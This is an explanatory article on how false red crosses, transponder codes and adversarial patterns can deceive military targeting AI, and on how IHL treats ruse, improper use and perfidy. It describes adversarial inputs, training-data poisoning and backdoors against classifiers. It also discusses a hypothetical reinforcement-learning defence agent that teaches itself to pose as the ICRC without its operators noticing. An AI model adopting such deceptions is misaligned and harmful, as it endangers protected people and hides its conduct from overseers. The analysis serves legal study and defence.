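# False protected emblems and false signals against military and surveillance AI, and how they are detected

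## Protected signs, false signals and the systems that read them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to label objects that cameras, radars and radio receivers detect, such as tanks, buses, ambulances and fishing boats. An adversary can try to deceive these systems by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck, transmitting a medical aircraft's identification code from a drone, or parking an inflatable missile launcher in a field. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids some of these deceptions and permits others.

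*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, 2026), published online by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US Military Academy, describes a hypothetical case. A surveillance platform detects a convoy on a contested highway at dusk. The vehicles use radio transponders to broadcast humanitarian identity codes, they move like a medical evacuation convoy, and their digital signatures match entries in a protected registry. The system labels the convoy medical and recommends not attacking it. A second system, which controls weapons, accepts the label and holds fire. Minutes later, the uncrewed vehicles release loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, and cause casualties among the defenders.

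### From sensor to decision

The decision to withhold the shot starts with sensors. A camera records light, a radar records echoes of its own pulses, and a receiver records signals from nearby transmitters. These sensors measure physical traces that usually accompany a legal status, not the status itself, so a deceiver who can produce the traces does not need to tamper with the enemy's software. The convoy produces such a trace by sending false codes over radio.

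Software then has to find objects in the data and name them. *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, a survey of military AI in the Russian magazine Эксперт, separates detection (locating an object) from recognition (determining what it resembles) and tracking (following its movement). Camouflage works against detection, because if the software never marks a vehicle as an object, no later step can label it. Recognition, which engineers also call classification, attaches a label and usually a score. For example, the models in the US military's Maven Smart System identify objects and assign confidence scores to potential targets, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. A high score means that the input resembles what the model learned to associate with the label, and a forger can aim for that resemblance. The forgery need not look like anything to a person. The Lieber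 Institute article gives the example of a transmitter that sends seemingly random noise, which the opposing classifier labels as a medical convoy.

Detection systems can also combine evidence from several sensors, which is called fusion. The convoy passes three checks (codes, movement, registry), and their agreement should raise confidence that it is medical, but how much depends on whether a single adversary could have arranged all three. Suppose, for illustration, that genuine medical convoys always show all three cues and that one hostile convoy in ten shows any given cue. If the cues occur independently among hostile convoys, only one in a thousand shows all three, and seeing all three multiplies the odds that the convoy is medical by 1,000. But if the hostile convoys that show one cue are deliberate imitators who reproduce all three, one in ten shows the full set and the factor drops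 to 10. In this example, treating the cues as independent when one party controls them overstates the evidence a hundredfold. A defender therefore gains more from a sensor that the deceiver did not expect or cannot reach than from another receiver for the same broadcast.

The fused label becomes a recommendation, which in the convoy case goes to a weapon system. The weapon system accepts the classification, and the scenario includes no second check of the vehicles, so anyone who deceives the surveillance platform also deceives the weapon system. US policy is to link such systems more closely. In a memorandum of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg suggested that Maven is increasingly central to a plan to fuse all US military sensors and assets across one network (DefenseScoop, 2026).

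The last step in the chain is usually a person, who sees false input second-hand, as a marking on a screen. Commanders tend to describe this person's role as approving strikes. That helps against a mistaken strike, because somebody has to look before it happens. It helps less against the convoy, because a vehicle labelled as medical generates no strike to approve, and a person may never see the false label.

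### The two errors a deceiver seeks

A deceiver wants the system to make one of two mistakes. The first is a missed target, where the system overlooks a real military object or mistakes it for something it must spare. The second is a false target, where the system treats a decoy, an empty position or a protected object as worth attacking.

When a system misses real targets, the deceiver's own forces stay alive or can get close. A decoy, which creates a false target, uses up the enemy's missiles and can expose the position of whoever fires them. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an article on the US law and policy site Just Security, concedes that bad actors may also misuse emblems, or slip false examples into a model's training data, to provoke public condemnation of the other side. It argues that an enemy's crime does not release anyone from the duty to protect civilians.

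False targets also arise without deception. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters near the Lebanese border after the family had also loaded water jugs. Just Security suggests that software built to spot car bombs may have nominated both cars, but it acknowledges that nobody can know how the attackers selected them. Its point that aid workers can resemble combatants is better supported. Aid workers travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, distribute supplies from guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and stay in regular contact with armed groups. A strike on an aid convoy is therefore poor evidence by itself that somebody tampered with the system that chose the target.

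A defender who demands stronger proof before accepting a medical label will spare fewer impostors but fire on more real ambulances, and relaxing the demand has the opposite effect. The defender needs better evidence to reduce both errors.

### What the emblems mark, and the signals that go with them

The rules come mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose text appears in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The protected emblems are the red cross, the red crescent and, since a further protocol of 2005, the red crystal. They mark medical units and transports, medical and religious personnel, and their equipment and supplies. Staff of aid organisations have legal protection as relief personnel, as Just Security explains, but their organisations' logos are not Geneva emblems, and a recognition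 model has to handle many different ones.

An emblem marks legal protection but does not create it. The UK Foreign Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996), which prints the identification rules as states amended them in 1993, specifies that these rules do not in themselves establish a right to protection. Painting an emblem on an ammunition truck gives it no legal protection. An unmarked field hospital keeps its protection, and under Article 12 of the Protocol this holds even if nobody has notified the enemy of its location.

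The emblem's design is simple partly because people had to be able to reproduce it rapidly in wartime, as D’Cunha and Vignati point out in an article for the ICRC. The same simplicity makes it easy to forge. By the 1970s the ICRC had also concluded that a visual sign alone could no longer provide effective protection, and the Protocol added "distinctive signals", which Annex I specifies:

- a flashing blue light;
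- a radio message that opens with an urgency signal and gives, among other things, the transport's call sign, position, number of vehicles and intended route;
- a radar transponder code, which the competent authorities assign and notify to all parties to the conflict;
- an underwater acoustic signal by which submarines can identify medical ships.

The Annex also provides for a form of machine vision by recommending black primer under the red part of the emblem, so that infrared instruments can detect it.

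Some of these signals are stronger evidence than others. Among aircraft, only medical ones may use the flashing blue light, but on land and at sea other vehicles may use it unless the parties have agreed to reserve it, so a blue light on a truck is weak evidence of protected status. Sweden rejected the amended rules' new articles on light and radio signals, partly because field experiments had shown that blue glass domes absorb more heat than other colours and risk shattering in the cold air at altitude. The Annex also does not require a signal to carry proof of who sent it, which is the larger gap for deception. A "digital emblem" now in development for computer systems would add such proof. D'Cunha and Vignati report that certain medical ships and aircraft use the distinctive signals today. The convoy case, with its coded trucks and registry, goes well beyond that practice.

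Under the Protocol, parties can also check suspect ships and aircraft in person. A warship may order many medical craft to stop (Article 23). A party may order a medical aircraft over territory it controls, or over disputed territory, to land for inspection (Article 30). If a medical aircraft has strayed into enemy-held airspace without the necessary agreement, the party that recognises it must make reasonable efforts to order it to land or to protect its own interests in some other way, and must allow time for compliance before attacking (Article 27). These measures take at least several minutes and require someone at the scene.

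### Doubt, and the loss of protection

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker who is in doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, must presume that it is not contributing to military action. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt, so whoever turns these rules into software has to choose one, and that choice determines how convincing an impostor must be. Someone posing as a civilian only needs to create reasonable doubt. A plainly military vehicle benefits less, because the presumption about objects covers only those with a normally civilian use.

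Genuine medical units can lose their protection, but only after a warning. Under Article 13, a civilian medical unit loses protection only if it is used, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and the enemy has given a warning that was ignored. The warning must set a reasonable time limit whenever appropriate. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 sets the same condition for military medical units, and Article 21 of the Protocol gives medical vehicles the same protection as mobile medical units.

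Article 13 also lists several things that do not count as harmful acts, though a classifier could easily score some of them as hostile. An armed man beside an ambulance does not prove fraud, because staff may carry light individual weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and sentries or an escort may guard the unit. Rifles taken from the wounded may still be there, and soldiers may be present for medical reasons.

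The convoy in the opening case was never a medical unit, so it had no protection to lose and the defenders owed it no warning. But they could not have known that from a distance. A real ambulance with a misbehaving crew might have acted just as suspiciously, and the defenders would have had to warn it.

### Ruse, improper use and perfidy

Article 37 defines perfidy as acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that he is entitled to protection under the law of armed conflict, or must grant it to someone else, "with intent to betray that confidence". It prohibits perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture an adversary. On its wording, a false medical convoy that destroyed only an unattended radar would fall outside the prohibition. The Lieber Institute article notes that the United States and Israel, which have not joined the Protocol, dispute the scope of this harm threshold.

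Article 37 gives as examples feigning surrender or truce, wounds or sickness, civilian status, and protected status through the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict. The red cross is not among these examples, but the list is only illustrative, and a false ambulance clearly fits the definition because an enemy must protect real ambulances.

Article 38 is easier to breach because it requires neither a victim nor a successful deception. It forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and any other emblem, sign or signal provided for by the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol. Because the wording includes signals, it covers a false medical transponder code as well as a false painted cross. It also forbids deliberate misuse of other recognised protective signs, such as the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property.

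Ruses remain lawful under Article 37, which lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A ruse must not invite trust in legal protection, and it must not break any other rule of IHL. Soldiers who attack in the enemy's uniform, for example, breach Article 39, even though wearing it is not a claim to legal protection.

Six cases show how these distinctions apply. The case of the bomber pilot comes from the Lieber Institute article, which treats his conduct as perfidy under the existing rule.

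| Conduct | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A unit drapes its tanks in netting so that software finds no vehicles in drone video | Ruse | Article 37 names camouflage |
| An artillery unit sets out dummy launchers and sends fake military radio traffic from the site | Ruse | Decoys and misinformation, with no appeal to legal protection |
| A driver puts a red cross on an ammunition truck and reaches the depot without incident | Improper use | Article 38 applies although nobody comes to harm |
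| An unarmed reconnaissance drone transmits a code reserved for medical aircraft | Improper use | Article 38 covers signals; the drone kills, injures and captures no one |
| A pilot broadcasts protected signals to get past an air defence system, and his bombs cause casualties | Perfidy | He invites trust in protection, betrays it, and people come to harm |
| The unmanned convoy shows medical identification, then releases munitions that cause casualties | Perfidy, if the rule covers the deception of a machine | Same elements, but software does the trusting |

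Using a false emblem to commit perfidy is also improper use, so a prosecutor who could not prove intent to betray could still rely on Article 38. The treaty's drafters did not have to consider whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy, but the convoy raises that question.

### How far AI chooses targets in 2026

Maven, built by the data company Palantir, is the most widely documented system. It grew out of a 2017 US project and combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface where users identify targets and weigh responses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already used it. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes how Maven, running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and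 prioritise targets in the war with Iran earlier in 2026. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing The Washington Post, attributes partly to AI.

Other armed forces use AI at different points in the chain. Israel has used a system called Habsora to identify buildings and another, Lavender, to identify people. NDTV, citing a Guardian report, puts the number of Lavender's potential human targets at 37,000. Эксперт reports that the Russian state company Rostec announced serial production of drone sights with neural-network target identification in November 2025, and that Ukrainian drones can hold a target chosen by a person in the camera image and keep steering towards it after the operator loses the link. Automated air defences go further and complete engagements without human intervention,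 though War on the Rocks stresses that they do so within narrow limits and on parameters that people set beforehand.

The official position on Maven is that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a March 2026 video reported by DefenseScoop. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Such statements establish that a person approves the strike, but not what that person was able to check. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this objection in testimony to members of the US Congress in September 2026, covered in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate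 control, and that the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

The US Army in Europe wants to be able to process more than 1,500 potential targets a day while defending against up to 1,200 incoming missiles and drones, with a human making each final decision, according to Fakti.bg's *САЩ ще използват AI за насочване при атаки с дронове и ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of a Business Insider interview. That is about one target a minute, around the clock. Even if several analysts shared the work, each would have little time to check whether a transponder code was genuine. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports no evidence that introducing Maven's AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

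It is unclear how often these systems check for protected signs. Just Security reports that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian actors, and that the emblems appear to be either absent from the training data of military models or treated as background noise. The opening case assumes a surveillance system that reads medical identification and acts on it. If Just Security is right, some systems now in use would not have been deceived by the convoy's medical signs, because they would not recognise even a real ambulance by such signs.

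## Does deceiving a machine count as perfidy?

Article 37 defines perfidy partly by the enemy's state of mind. He has "confidence" in a claim to legal protection and comes to believe that he must respect it. A classifier only assigns labels and scores, and has no such state of mind. In the convoy case, one machine produced the label "medical" and a second held fire because of it, so nobody may have believed the claim before the munitions launched.

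Lawyers disagree about whether deceiving a machine counts as perfidy. The treaty does not mention machines, and both sides rely largely on commentaries and expert manuals that bind no state. In *AI Warfare and the Law* (2025), Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, lists the meaning of "confidence" and "belief" among the field's continuing difficulties. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 on cyber operations (2017) discusses malware that poses as authentic software and makes an enemy's pacemaker fail. According to *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (Price, 2020), a majority of the manual's experts considered this perfidy, while the others held that confidence "presupposes human involvement". *Scenario 15*, a teaching case from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, raises a similar problem with a diabetic commander's insulin pump.

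### The narrow reading

Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, defends the minority view that only deceiving a human counts as perfidy. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, and nobody can kill or injure a computer. Computers also have no beliefs. In criminal law, both the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes and the US rules for military commissions require that the perpetrator invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

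The point about killing is weaker than it looks, because the person killed need not be the person deceived. In an example from the Tallinn Manual, a unit emails a false offer of surrender and then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept it. That is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email. The wording of the crimes is a stronger argument, but it governs the prosecution of individuals, and the duties states owe each other under Article 37 could be wider than the crimes their courts can punish.

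Price also argues that a machine cannot extend confidence because it only does what its programming dictates. The pacemaker in his example checks whether an update meets certain conditions, and legal protection is not among them. This argument fits the convoy less well, because the surveillance platform produced a label that stands for legal protection, and its designers had tied that label to a recommendation not to attack. Price answers that labels do not change the process. A program that logs "update accepted due to civilian, non-combatant status" still does not assess anybody's status, and the legal decision stays with the commander. But if the decision stays with the commander, one could equally say that whoever deceives the software deceives the commander who delegated the decision to it.

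Price's main policy argument compares military software to passwords. An army may lawfully use the enemy's passwords and countersigns, because every army has to guard its own. It generally may not fight in the enemy's uniform or under the enemy's flag, because flags and uniforms cannot identify an army that hides them or keeps changing them. Price treats software like a password, which its owner is responsible for keeping secure. A medical transponder code, however, seems more like a flag. All parties to the conflict know it, so it cannot stay secret, and a party that changed it without telling the enemy would endanger its own medical aircraft.

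Price concedes that his reading has an odd result. Killing the pacemaker's owner with malware is perfidy if he has to accept the false update on his phone, but not if the same update installs automatically. Price replies that combatants are lawful targets in any case, and that the rule exists to protect trust between people, which tricking software does not damage. This last claim is doubtful, because an air defence crew that loses comrades to a drone with a forged medical code will trust such codes less, even if only the crew's software accepted the forgery.

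An older treaty, the Hague Regulations of 1907, gives some support to the view that deceiving a machine can count as perfidy. It forbids killing or wounding "treacherously" and does not mention belief. Price accepts that "treacherously" is broad enough to include deceiving software, but he thinks the word is too vague to decide the question.

### The functional reading

White, Kwik and Velenczei, who devised the convoy case for the Lieber Institute, treat a system as having relied on a signal if it classifies an object as protected and therefore suppresses an attack that would otherwise have been lawful. In their view, perfidy between AI systems occurs when someone simulates a protected cue, aims it at the enemy system's recognition process, induces that system to hold back, and exploits the restraint to harm people. They limit this to deliberate conduct by the humans who design or operate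 the deceiving system.

They argue from the purpose of the rule. Armed forces can restrain themselves only if signals of protection are reliable, and it should not matter whether a person or a machine acting for a person reads the signal. They add that the narrow reading would leave the systems that best follow the law the most exposed, which would give armed forces a reason to make their systems ignore protective signs.

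Two of the three had recently leaned the other way. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, preferred the view that Article 37 refers to a human, since machines "are just executing their programming". Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, judged autonomous AI's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense "highly limited, if not impossible, under current understandings". The 2026 article does not rely on any new treaty or judgment to justify the change, which leaves it open to the objection that a purpose, however sound, cannot override the word "believe" in the text.

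In practice the two readings will often give the same result, because a person usually operates the machine or acts on its output. Velenczei points out that belief is easier to establish when a human operates the system remotely, since the deceiver then fools the operator through it. A commander who sees "medical" on a screen and calls off a strike has also formed a belief, which is enough on Price's reasoning. The narrow reading therefore makes legality depend on how the defender has staffed the system, which the deceiver usually cannot see, so the same transmission could be perfidy against one air defence battery but not another.

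### A copied code, a burst of noise and an unknown label

The choice of reading matters least when an aircraft transmits a copied transponder code, because Article 38 forbids the transmission under either reading, whether a person or a machine receives it. If the aircraft then kills someone, the act is also perfidy under the functional reading, but under the narrow reading it is perfidy only if a person believed the code. The choice therefore affects which breach a prosecutor can charge.

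The question matters more when a transmitter sends a signal that people would take for noise but that makes the enemy's model label the source a medical convoy. Nobody has displayed an emblem or sent a recognised signal, so Article 38 as written probably does not apply. Price discusses a visual version, in which a weapon reads stickers on soldiers' clothing as a red cross but people see no cross. He proposes widening the rule on emblems to cover such images, which suggests he thinks it does not cover them now. On the narrow reading of perfidy, an army could therefore use the noise to get a strike force past a fully automated defence without breaking either rule. White, Kwik and Velenczei compare the noise to a false emblem if the deceiver designed it to obtain protected treatment and then exploited that treatment.

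Their reading is hardest to defend here. No real ambulance identifies itself by that noise, so misusing it does not discredit any sign that ambulances depend on, and the model's owner can try to retrain the model. But a commander who learns that his system's "medical" label is unreliable may start to disregard it, and real ambulances would then suffer much as they do from forged crosses. The authors accept that the line between perfidy and electronic warfare may be hard to draw in practice.

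A deceiver may also not know how the software has labelled him. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines soldiers whose patterned sunglasses stop an autonomous tank from firing at them because its software labels them as ICRC staff. The soldiers' own engineers cannot observe whether the label is ICRC staff, civilians or trees, and know only that the glasses work.

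If those soldiers then kill someone, perfidy is hard to establish on either reading, because nobody meant to betray confidence in legal protection. From the engineers' point of view, the glasses are closer to camouflage. Kwik distinguishes inputs designed to produce a protected label from inputs designed only to avoid the label "soldier", and thinks intent is easier to establish for the first kind. But a test that depends on knowledge gives the engineers a reason not to find out which label the glasses produce. If they captured a tank and read its records, they would find it much harder to defend further use of the glasses.

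### When the deception is itself an attack

Perfidy concerns deceptions that make an enemy refrain from attacking. A deceiver may instead want the enemy's system to fire at the wrong target, which raises the question of which side is the attacker. Under IHL, the attacker must verify targets, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and take precautions. Kwik fears that neither side will do any of this if each can claim that the other was in control.

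He considers deceptive inputs, which are patterns placed where the system's sensors will detect them, and poisoning, which is adding false examples to the training data. A backdoor combines the two, since the deceiver trains a hidden response into the model and later displays the trigger. His Lieber Institute post lists six military uses for these techniques, shown in the first six rows below. The last row comes from his journal article, which classifies deceptions by what the deceiver intends and can foresee.

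| Aim of the deception | Example | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one's own forces | Patches that make soldiers invisible to an autonomous tank | Normally not |
| Give one's own forces a protected label | Sunglasses that make soldiers "Red Cross staff" | Normally not, though it may be perfidy |
| Cause friendly fire | A poisoned model that labels its owner's tanks as the enemy's | Yes |
| Turn fire on civilians | Figurines that sentry guns classify as rifles | Yes |
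| Fake a risk to civilians | Dozens of imaginary civilians around a military compound | Normally not |
| Destroy trust in the system | Errors of any kind, until the owner withdraws it | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Waste the enemy's fire | Imaginary tanks that draw shots away from a real column | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

Deceptions that make a system hold fire do not normally count as attacks because they reduce violence, although Kwik notes that a broader view would count a serious enough loss of military capacity as an attack. Imaginary civilians resemble human shields, whose presence deters an attack. Kwik's first instinct is that they are not human shields in law, since no real civilian is in danger, but he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

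The foreseeability test is the contested part. The commentary to the Oslo Manual (2020), a non-binding expert guide to topics such as cyber operations, treats a hacker as the attacker if he chooses the targets or intends indiscriminate fire. If he merely foresees such fire, the attacker's duties appear to stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik reports that Boothby similarly speaks of a "parry", in which someone turns violence away from its intended object without using the weapon as his own. British intelligence did something comparable in the Second World War, when its false reports led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake.

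Kwik wants a stricter rule for AI because people often cannot see the patterns involved. If the owner cannot notice the deception before the weapon fires, the deceiver may be the only one able to protect the civilians nearby. Under Kwik's test, a backdoor is more likely than poisoning to count as an attack, because the deceiver controls when and where a backdoor takes effect, while a poisoned model may go into use months later in circumstances the deceiver cannot predict.

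Kwik's fictional figurine case illustrates the test. Alpha's army occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One day the guns kill dozens of civilians walking home from the market, all carrying a turtle figurine that a vendor had handed out that morning. Public outrage forces Alpha to withdraw the guns. Its investigators later conclude that Beta, the enemy, had made the figurines with a pattern that led the software to classify them as rifles. The case is based on a real experiment in which an image classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle.

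In a post for the Lieber Institute, Kwik treats handing out the figurines as an attack by Beta, carried out through Alpha's guns, because Beta wanted civilians to die. Beta thereby violated the ban on attacking civilians in Article 51 of the Protocol, and those responsible may have committed a war crime. The answer is less certain if Beta only wanted the guns to waste ammunition and did not care what they fired at. Kwik's test would still make this an attack, because anyone who distributes such objects at a market can foresee that civilians will carry them. Under the Oslo Manual's approach, Alpha would probably remain the attacker, and Beta would have only more general duties of care towards civilians.

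In both versions, Alpha must monitor its guns and intervene when they endanger civilians unexpectedly, though Kwik limits Alpha's responsibility to deceptions it could have foreseen and identified. Beta did not commit perfidy in either version, because Article 37 covers false claims to protection, whereas the figurines made protected people look like combatants.

### An agent that might teach itself to pose as the Red Cross

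In all these cases a person chose the deception. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, asks whether software could develop a deception without being instructed to. It considers a cyber defence agent, a program that detects intrusions into a military network and decides how to respond. Engineers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. The reward might be for keeping the number of successful attacks low.

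Such agents can commonly deploy decoys, including fake systems that resemble someone else's. An agent might find in historical data that attackers hit ICRC systems less often, or read web pages that associate the ICRC with "protection". If law-abiding opponents attacked the agent's network less when it was disguised as the ICRC's, the agent would adopt the disguise, and its operators might not notice.

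This is a prediction based on what such agents can do, and Kwik and Wiese describe no experiment in which one did it. The prediction depends largely on their assumption that the opponent obeys the law. An agent that learns by trial and error learns only from differences in reward. If it trains against simulated attackers that ignore who owns a network, posing as the ICRC brings no more reward than any other disguise, so training does not favour it. A researcher could test the prediction by training one agent against attackers that spare humanitarian networks and another against attackers that don't, then comparing how often each agent chooses the protected identity.

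If an agent did use the ICRC's emblem in this way, its operators' ignorance would probably be no defence under Article 38. Kwik and Wiese read the ban on improper use as absolute, so it also would not matter whether the disguise deceived a human analyst or another AI system. The strictness makes sense because soldiers have to respect a red cross on sight, without asking who put it there or why, and every false one makes that harder, whatever the intent behind it.

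Perfidy requires an intent to betray because it has no fixed list of signs. Without that requirement, the rule could also cover a soldier who looks like a civilian by accident. The law does not recognise such an intent in a defence agent, and an agent that only protects a network does not kill, injure or capture anyone.

A fake website that displays a red cross is a fairly plain case of misusing the emblem online, but lawyers dispute whether a domain name, an internet address or a pattern of traffic is an "indicator" at all. The Tallinn Manual's experts split over an email that merely appears to come from an icrc.org address. Kwik and Wiese think it seems permissible for a purely defensive agent to pose as an ordinary civilian network. As safeguards, they propose training the agent further, with people putting certain identities off limits, and giving emblems cryptographic proof of origin.

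### Who intended it, and who can prove it

When a false signal leads to deaths, a prosecutor must identify a person who had the necessary intent. Boothby notes that machines have no criminal responsibility and that a commander who is unaware of a crime lacks intent and knowledge. He asks whether the software's designer could be the perpetrator, and whether the commander should have known about the crime. States may be easier to hold to account than individuals. Pacholska, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that some military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility.

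White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that a state might explain away a deception as an unforeseen by-product of machine learning. To check this claim, investigators would need access to the system and knowledge of earlier design choices, and the suspected state has good reason to withhold both. White and colleagues also leave open what standard of foreseeability or recklessness should apply to a state that deploys a system capable of discovering deceptive tactics.

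Technical evidence can help show intent. Kwik argues that a backdoor gives its builder so much control over the error and its timing that the builder almost certainly wanted the result. A printed pattern is usually weaker evidence, and the deceiver can remove it after it has worked. Often only the owner of the deceived system can work out what went wrong, so an owner that keeps poor records may be unable to prove the deception.

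### Whether machines are harder to deceive

Boothby has also argued, as White, Kwik and Velenczei report, that AI systems may in some respects be less susceptible to perfidy than soldiers because they feel no fear or stress, and no empathy for the wounded. The three authors partly accept this but reply that a deceiver would exploit how consistently the system follows rules. An enemy can probe such a system and work out what makes it hold fire. Velenczei recounts Boothby's own example of a weapon programmed to hold fire for a white flag and an adversary who abuses the flag to attack.

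Both sides can be right, since a machine might ignore a feigned injury that would stop a soldier, yet accept a forged code every time. A sentry who falls for a trick can warn the others, but every copy of a model is likely to make the same mistake until somebody corrects it. Kwik expects systems in the same fleet will usually share a base model, so one successful deception could work against all of them.

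Legal argument cannot establish how large either effect is. The convoy, the sunglasses, the figurines and the self-taught impostor are hypothetical cases that lawyers devised to test rules, so they do not show how often armed forces meet false protected signals, or how often a pattern works against a model the deceiver has never been able to examine.

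## When is a protected sign still worth trusting?

How much trust a protected sign deserves depends on what share of the objects showing it do so falsely, and that share depends on how much protection the sign still brings. Researchers often study such loops with signalling games, in which one player knows something and sends a message about it to a second player, who must act on the message without being able to check it. The results follow from assumed incentives rather than observations of armed forces, so the numbers in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

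### A game with one sign and two choices

The sender is a vehicle crew, either medical or military, which may or may not show a red cross. The receiver, a gun crew or its software, sees the cross but not the cargo, and either holds fire or attacks. Let f be the share of marked vehicles that are false, L the cost of striking a genuine one, and D the cost of sparing a false one. Holding fire costs fD on average and attacking costs (1 − f)L, so holding is the cheaper choice while

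f < L/(L + D).

If striking a real ambulance is as bad as sparing an impostor, the receiver does better to hold fire unless more than 50% of marked vehicles are impostors. If it is nine times as bad, that threshold rises to 90%, so holding fire is still better when 80% of marked vehicles are impostors.

This formula describes incentives and does not make an attack legal. A commander who believes most red crosses in his sector are false still owes protection to every real ambulance.

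Let G be a military crew's gain if a false cross makes the receiver hold fire, c its expected loss from showing one (through prosecution, say, or retaliation against its own side's ambulances), and h the probability that the receiver honours a cross. The crew benefits from faking while hG exceeds c. If c is larger than G, nobody fakes and the sign is fully reliable. If c is smaller, military crews keep adding crosses until they run out of vehicles or until f reaches the threshold and the receiver starts to shoot at some marked vehicles. At the threshold the two sides reach an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, and h = c/G. If the expected loss from a false cross is a fifth of the gain, the receiver honours a cross one time in five, even on a real ambulance.

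Published models have a similar structure. In *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026), the sender in some cases randomises its messages just enough to make the receiver indifferent between two actions, and the receiver then takes the one the sender wants. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a weak defender always copies a strong one's signal when the signal's cost is below a threshold, and only sometimes when the cost is above it.

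### The compliance paradox

The equilibrium value of h does not depend on L or D. If an army comes to care more about ambulances, so that L doubles, the threshold rises and the enemy can mark more of its trucks before the army's crews begin to shoot. But h stays at c/G, so real ambulances are no safer. The more reliably an army's systems honour the cross, the more an impostor gains, up to G, and the stronger the pressure on the army to ignore the sign. White, Kwik and Velenczei call this problem the "compliance paradox" in their Lieber Institute article, and their case for the functional reading rested partly on it.

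False signals made soldiers distrust real ones before software was involved. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) recounts that Japanese soldiers in the Second World War sometimes showed a white flag to lure US soldiers into the open and kill them. US soldiers and marines responded by ignoring white flags and no longer taking Japanese prisoners, so soldiers who sincerely wanted to surrender had no way to do so.

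The law does not allow armies to lower h when fakes multiply, so the remaining options are to raise the cost of faking, c, or reduce the gain from it, G. Punishment raises c. A defender can reduce G without firing at anyone, for example by stopping marked vehicles at a distance where an impostor could do little harm.

Distrust of a protected sign can also make the sign less reliable. *Truth and Deception* (2026) distinguishes the cost of lying, which a sender incurs for a false report, from the cost of deception, which depends on how wrong the receiver's belief ends up. This resembles the distinction between improper use and perfidy. Whenever deception has any cost, the model has an equilibrium in which receivers take a higher report to mean worse news and senders adjust their reports to match. Similarly, gun crews might come to read a red cross as a sign of trouble. Real medics would then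 have a reason to cover theirs, and most of the crosses still on display would be false.

### Adding a detector

Suppose the receiver also has a detector for false markings on vehicles. It catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. If 10 of 1,000 marked vehicles are false, the detector flags 9 of them and about 50 of the 990 genuine vehicles, so about 85% of its alarms fall on genuine ones. If 100 of the 1,000 are false, that share drops to about 33%.

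| | 10 false in 1,000 | 100 false in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False vehicles flagged | 9 | 90 |
| Genuine vehicles flagged | 49.5 | 45 |
| Share of alarms that fall on genuine vehicles | 85% | 33% |
| Share of unflagged vehicles that are false | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second column has ten times as many false vehicles, while the number of genuine vehicles that could set off a false alarm falls only from 990 to 900. An alarm multiplies the odds that a vehicle is false by 18 (90% divided by 5%), so odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 5.5, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1.

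Forgetting the starting odds is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. It limits this detector too. If the detector caught all 10 false vehicles instead of 9, genuine vehicles would still account for 83% of alarms. If it still caught 9 but wrongly flagged only one genuine vehicle in 1,000, genuine vehicles would account for about 10%.

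The UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is also costly and proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. For a flagged ambulance, the closest equivalent would be to hold fire and look again with another sensor.

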